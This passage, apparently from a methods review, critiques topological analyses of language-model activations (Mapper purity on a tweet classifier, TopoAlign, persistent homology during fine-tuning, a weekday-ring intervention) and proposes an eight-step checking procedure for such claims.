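Rair and colleagues applied Mapper to RoBERTa-Large, a language model they had fine-tuned to detect offensive tweets. They used six lenses, 40 intervals, an overlap of 30%, and HDBSCAN with cosine distance and a minimum cluster size of 2. They built separate graphs for tweets on which three, four or all five annotators agreed.

Their main result is that, averaged over the lenses, at least 98% of connected components were 90% pure in the model's predicted label. They interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning organises the activations into separate regions, each with one prediction, even for tweets that annotators disagreed on.

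Since a cluster can have only two tweets, some components would be pure by chance. A component with fewer than ten tweets reaches 90% only if all its predictions agree. If a share q of the tweets is offensive, the chance that k random tweets agree is

q^k + (1 − q)^k.

The table assumes that predictions are offensive as often as the true labels.

| Tweets in the component | Three annotators agree (45.1% offensive) | Four agree (39.6%) | All five agree (21.1%) |
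|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 52% | 67% |
| 3 | 26% | 28% | 50% |
| 5 | 7% | 9% | 31% |

Even if every component were a pair, chance would make at most two thirds of them pure, so small components alone cannot account for the 98%. But that figure counts every component equally, whatever its size. If a graph of 800 tweets had one mixed component of 764 and 18 pure pairs, 94.7% of its components would be pure, although nearly all the tweets would be in the mixed one. Rair and colleagues report the same percentage for one of the random lenses on the most disputed tweets, but they do not report component sizes, so readers cannot tell how much of the data the pure components contain.

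HDBSCAN also discarded between 20% and 27% of the tweets as noise when Mapper was applied to the fine-tuned model with the two lenses most closely related to the classes. Rair and colleagues say that the discarded tweets often include ambiguous ones and ones near the boundary. These are the tweets most likely to make a component impure, so a fairer measure would count them as failures.

High purity is less surprising because the classifier computes its prediction from the same vector that Mapper clusters, so tweets with similar vectors tend to get the same prediction. The two random lenses gave purities between 94% and 100%, so high purity doesn't require a lens related to the classes. A simpler statistic, the share of tweets whose nearest neighbour has the same predicted label, might show the same thing without a graph.

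The share of components that met the 90% purity threshold for true labels fell to 31.5% for the most disputed tweets. The model's accuracy on these tweets is only 61.5%, so a large component with a single predicted label would typically match the true labels of about that share of its tweets, far below the threshold. Low accuracy could therefore explain the contrast with predicted labels, which Rair and colleagues present as something that accuracy doesn't reveal.

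The result is also less general than the paper suggests. It describes near-perfect prediction purity in the other models tested, but reports only 54% to 69% for BERT-Base and 63% to 67% for DistilBERT. Both models are about as accurate as RoBERTa-Large on the most disputed tweets. Whole components can therefore be impure even when similar vectors have similar predictions. The difference may come from the point clouds or from how the clustering rule treats them.

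The evidence supports the claim that, in most of the groups HDBSCAN found in RoBERTa-Large's final layer, the points share a prediction. The stronger claim that each class occupies many separate regions needs to be tested against a null model with only one region per class. An analyst could sample points from one Gaussian for each predicted class, using that class's mean and covariance, and build the graph again. If the sampled classes also broke into dozens of components, the analysis settings would explain the fragmentation.

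### Settings taken from earlier studies

In *TopoAlign*, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool that compares two Mapper graphs of the same inputs. In one example, they fine-tuned BERT-Base to classify the meanings of 4,872 words, mainly prepositions, and compared the final layer after two and six epochs (passes through the training data). They took the norm lens, 50 intervals and 50% overlap from *TopoBERT*, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers.

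| Study | Points per graph | Intervals | Points per interval, ignoring overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathore and colleagues, InceptionV1 | 300,000 | 70 | 4,286 |
| Purvine and colleagues, one position per image | 50,000 | 40 | 1,250 |
| Yan and colleagues | 4,872 | 50 | 97 |
| Rair and colleagues | 856 to 1,292 | 40 | 21 to 32 |

Reusing settings prevents an analyst from tuning them to produce a particular result. But similar numbers of intervals leave very different numbers of points in each interval, so settings that suit one cloud may fragment another. The choice of vector norm as the lens also needs checking, because BERT normalises its vectors at the end of every layer and their norms may vary little. *TopoAct*, the ResNet-18 study and *TopoAlign* come from overlapping research groups, so their shared choice of lens isn't independent evidence that it works.

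Yan and colleagues found more components with mixed meanings after two epochs of fine-tuning than after six, and suggest that fine-tuning gradually separates the meanings. This is plausible, but the comparison covers one training run, and an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the vectors might show the change equally well.

Their matching of regions between the graphs depends on further settings. With the default weights, they found 78 matching pairs, and one component of the earlier graph was split among seven of them. When they increased the weight on that graph's edges, the seven pairs became one. They present the matches as a starting point for exploration. A claim that a region split or merged during training would need to hold across a range of weights.

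### Persistent homology during fine-tuning

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually many checks on its own results. The researchers fine-tuned TinyLlama, Gemma-3, Phi-3-mini and Mistral, which are language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Only Phi-3-mini had already been trained to follow instructions. The researchers trained one copy of each model on helpful responses, one on harmless responses and one on a mixture.

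At each saved checkpoint they did the following:

1. Run 250 fixed prompts of one type through the model and keep the final token's vector at each of five layers.
2. Draw 64 overlapping subsamples of 160 vectors from each cloud and compute H0 and H1 with Euclidean distance.
3. Reduce each diagram to 41 numbers (19 for H0, 21 for H1, and the ratio of loops to components), then average them over the subsamples.
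4. Measure the change between consecutive checkpoints by a Wasserstein distance between their H1 diagrams.

They claim that most topological change happens early in fine-tuning, that the three training objectives have distinguishable effects, and that topology reveals changes that simple measures of behaviour miss.

#### The Gaussian comparison

For comparison, round Gaussian clouds with the same number of points and dimensions had about 238 loops and an H0 entropy of about 5.07, which is the maximum for 160 points (ln 159 = 5.069).

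Malhotra and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models had entropies close to the maximum, where even large changes in the bars have little effect on entropy. If 79 of 159 equal bars shrank to half their length, the entropy would fall only from 5.07 to 5.01. A fall means only that the bars have become less equal, which could result from clusters, outliers or a few dominant directions. Malhotra and colleagues call the fall in their three base models "compression", but the entropy alone doesn't support that description.

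The 238 loops show that a raw loop count can't be evidence of learned structure here. The round cloud is a weak null for testing anything else. Comparing each checkpoint with a null that has the same covariance would show how much of the change in the diagrams follows from the changing covariance.

#### Does the topology change early?

To test whether change is concentrated early, the paper calculated the share of total H1 movement that fell in the first third of the checkpoints, then recalculated it with the checkpoints in shuffled order. The observed share was significantly larger than the shuffled shares in 11 of 12 combinations of model and objective, with p-values from about 0.001 to 0.024. The exception, Gemma trained on helpful responses, had a p-value of 0.12. A Holm correction for the 12 tests would leave about nine results below 0.05.

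The early peak also appeared with three seeds in each of the three retrained models, so it is reproducible. But shuffling puts early and late checkpoints next to each other, which creates large jumps throughout the sequence. Many quantities that change quickly at first and slowly later would therefore pass the shuffling test. The cloud's average position, its total variance and the average distance between its points all showed the early peak too.

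Malhotra and colleagues argue that persistent homology adds something because these simpler measures soon settled, while the H1 movement stayed higher. Random movement of individual vectors could also explain this. If each of the 250 vectors keeps moving a distance d in its own random direction, the average position moves only about d/16 because most of the movement cancels, but the distances between individual points keep changing and so do the short loops. A better baseline than the three they used would be the average distance each prompt's vector moves between checkpoints.

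#### Do the training objectives differ?

Two subsamples of 160 vectors from the same 250 share about 102 vectors on average. When Malhotra and colleagues treated the 64 subsamples as independent, the p-values for differences between objectives fell far below 0.05. They recognised this as an error and used averages for each checkpoint and layer instead, but they still use significance counts from subsamples to argue that the differences are concentrated at the final token. For Phi-3, pooling the last 16 tokens reduced the significant comparisons from 12 of 30 to none, though that contrast is only exploratory.

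Their proper test compares whole training runs. For each objective, they average the 41 numbers at every checkpoint. The statistic U is the sum of the squared distances between the three resulting trajectories. With one run per objective, shuffling the labels never changes U, so the test has no defined p-value. They therefore retrained three models for the first 50 steps, with three seeds per objective. The p-values were 0.998 for TinyLlama, 0.92 for Gemma and 0.93 for Mistral, so there was no sign of a difference between objectives in those steps.

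The paper gives the smallest possible p-value as 1/1,681, because nine runs can be assigned to three named groups of three in 1,680 ways. But U doesn't depend on the names of the groups, so the 1,680 assignments count each division of the runs six times, and only 280 divisions are different. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/280, or about 0.0036. This change doesn't affect the reported results, but it would matter for a strong result that also had to remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

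All three p-values are at least 0.92, which would happen only about once in 2,000 times if the tests were independent and the null hypothesis were true. A likely reason is that runs with the same seed resemble one another. The real groups each contain all three seeds, so their averages are similar, whereas many shuffled groups contain an uneven mix. The published test could therefore have missed a real early difference. Shuffling objectives only among runs with the same seed would correct for this, but it allows only 36 different divisions, so the p-value could not fall below 0.028.

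Malhotra and colleagues say the objectives separate mainly by the end of training. Some summary numbers differed by one to two standard deviations at that point, but each objective had only one full run per model. Checkpoints and layers from one run share its seed, so intervals calculated from them don't measure how much a run with a different seed would differ.

#### Which claims survive

| Claim | Evidence | Assessment |
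|---|---|---|
| Activations change most early in fine-tuning | 11 of 12 order tests; peak repeated across seeds | supported |
| The early change is specifically topological | simpler measures show the same peak | not established |
| Objectives leave different traces | no difference found in the first 50 steps; one full run each | not established |
| A model's starting state determines whether entropy rises or falls | fell in three base models, rose in one instruction-tuned model | suggestive |
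| Topology changes before the output does | earlier in 5 of 9 cases, by one checkpoint; tied in 4 | weak |

The comparison with behaviour is also limited because Malhotra and colleagues measured refusals on only 60 prompts. Refusal rates in the base models stayed at 2% to 3%, or one or two refusals, but a more sensitive measure of the output did change during training. They could test the role of the starting state by fine-tuning the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, since Phi-3 differs from the others in more than its earlier training.

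### The weekday ring under intervention

None of these results shows that a network uses the branch or loop. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output, as Gupta and colleagues did with the ring of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B.

When the activation moved along the ring from one day to the next, the output did too. This supports the causal claim that position on the ring affects which day the model treats as present. Few loops found in activations have this kind of evidence.

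The same experiment counts against the stronger claim that the ring is a continuous scale, because the output changed in jumps. A persistence diagram would look the same whether the ring was continuous or made of separate points, since seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 form a loop that lasts from 0.87 to 1.95.

The time-of-day test shows why an intervention needs a control. Pushing the activation along the ring did not change the predicted hour. On its own, this result could have meant that the push was too weak, but an equal push off the ring did change the hour, which ruled this out.

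### A checking procedure

The steps below start with those that need only the existing activations, because a claim that fails one of them may not need to be tested with new data or an intervention.

1. State the claim. Name the layer, the feature and the inputs expected on each part of it. Say whether the claim concerns one network or a type of network, and whether the network is supposed to have learned the feature or to use it. The claim fails at this step if no possible result would count against it, or if its wording changes after the graph is drawn.

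2. Fix the settings. Choose the lens or metric, the cover, the clustering rule and the test statistic for reasons related to the claim, and confirm on a simulated example that they could detect the feature. A simulated loop that doesn't appear is a failure of the method. So is a pair of findings from the same layer that each need their own settings.

3. Vary the settings. Change each one over a range chosen in advance and report how often the feature appears, along with the cycle rank and the number of components. A loop that exists at 24 intervals but not at 22 or 26 has failed. If the feature appears in part of the range, the claim should be limited to that part.

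4. Resample the independent units. Leave out or redraw whole prompts, images or training runs, and match the feature by the inputs it contains. Failure can mean that a branch disappears along with one prompt template, or that a difference between objectives is no larger than the difference between seeds. A p-value that keeps falling as the analyst draws more subsamples shows that the wrong unit is being counted.

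5. Run null models. Include one that keeps every simpler property that might explain the feature, such as the covariance, the component sizes or the shared seeds. The claim fails if null data produce an equally strong feature more often than the chosen error rate allows. A statistic at its maximum in both real and null data, like an entropy of 5.07 for 160 points, can't distinguish them. The analyst should also calculate the smallest possible p-value first.

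6. Compare with simpler statistics. Try accuracy, variance, nearest-neighbour agreement and the distance each vector moves. If one of these shows the same pattern, the finding may be true, but the topology has added nothing to it. When the aim is prediction, failure means that adding the topological numbers doesn't improve predictions on held-out data.

7. Test on fresh data. Collect new inputs, keep all the earlier choices and run the analysis once. A claim about a type of network also needs newly trained networks. A missing fork is an obvious failure, but so is a fork whose branches contain different kinds of input from those predicted.

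8. Intervene. Move activations along the feature, predict how the output should change, and compare the effect with an equal push in other directions. If the output doesn't respond, or responds just as much to the other pushes, there is no evidence that the network uses the feature. If it responds in jumps, a claim about a continuous scale has failed, even though a claim about separate states may stand.
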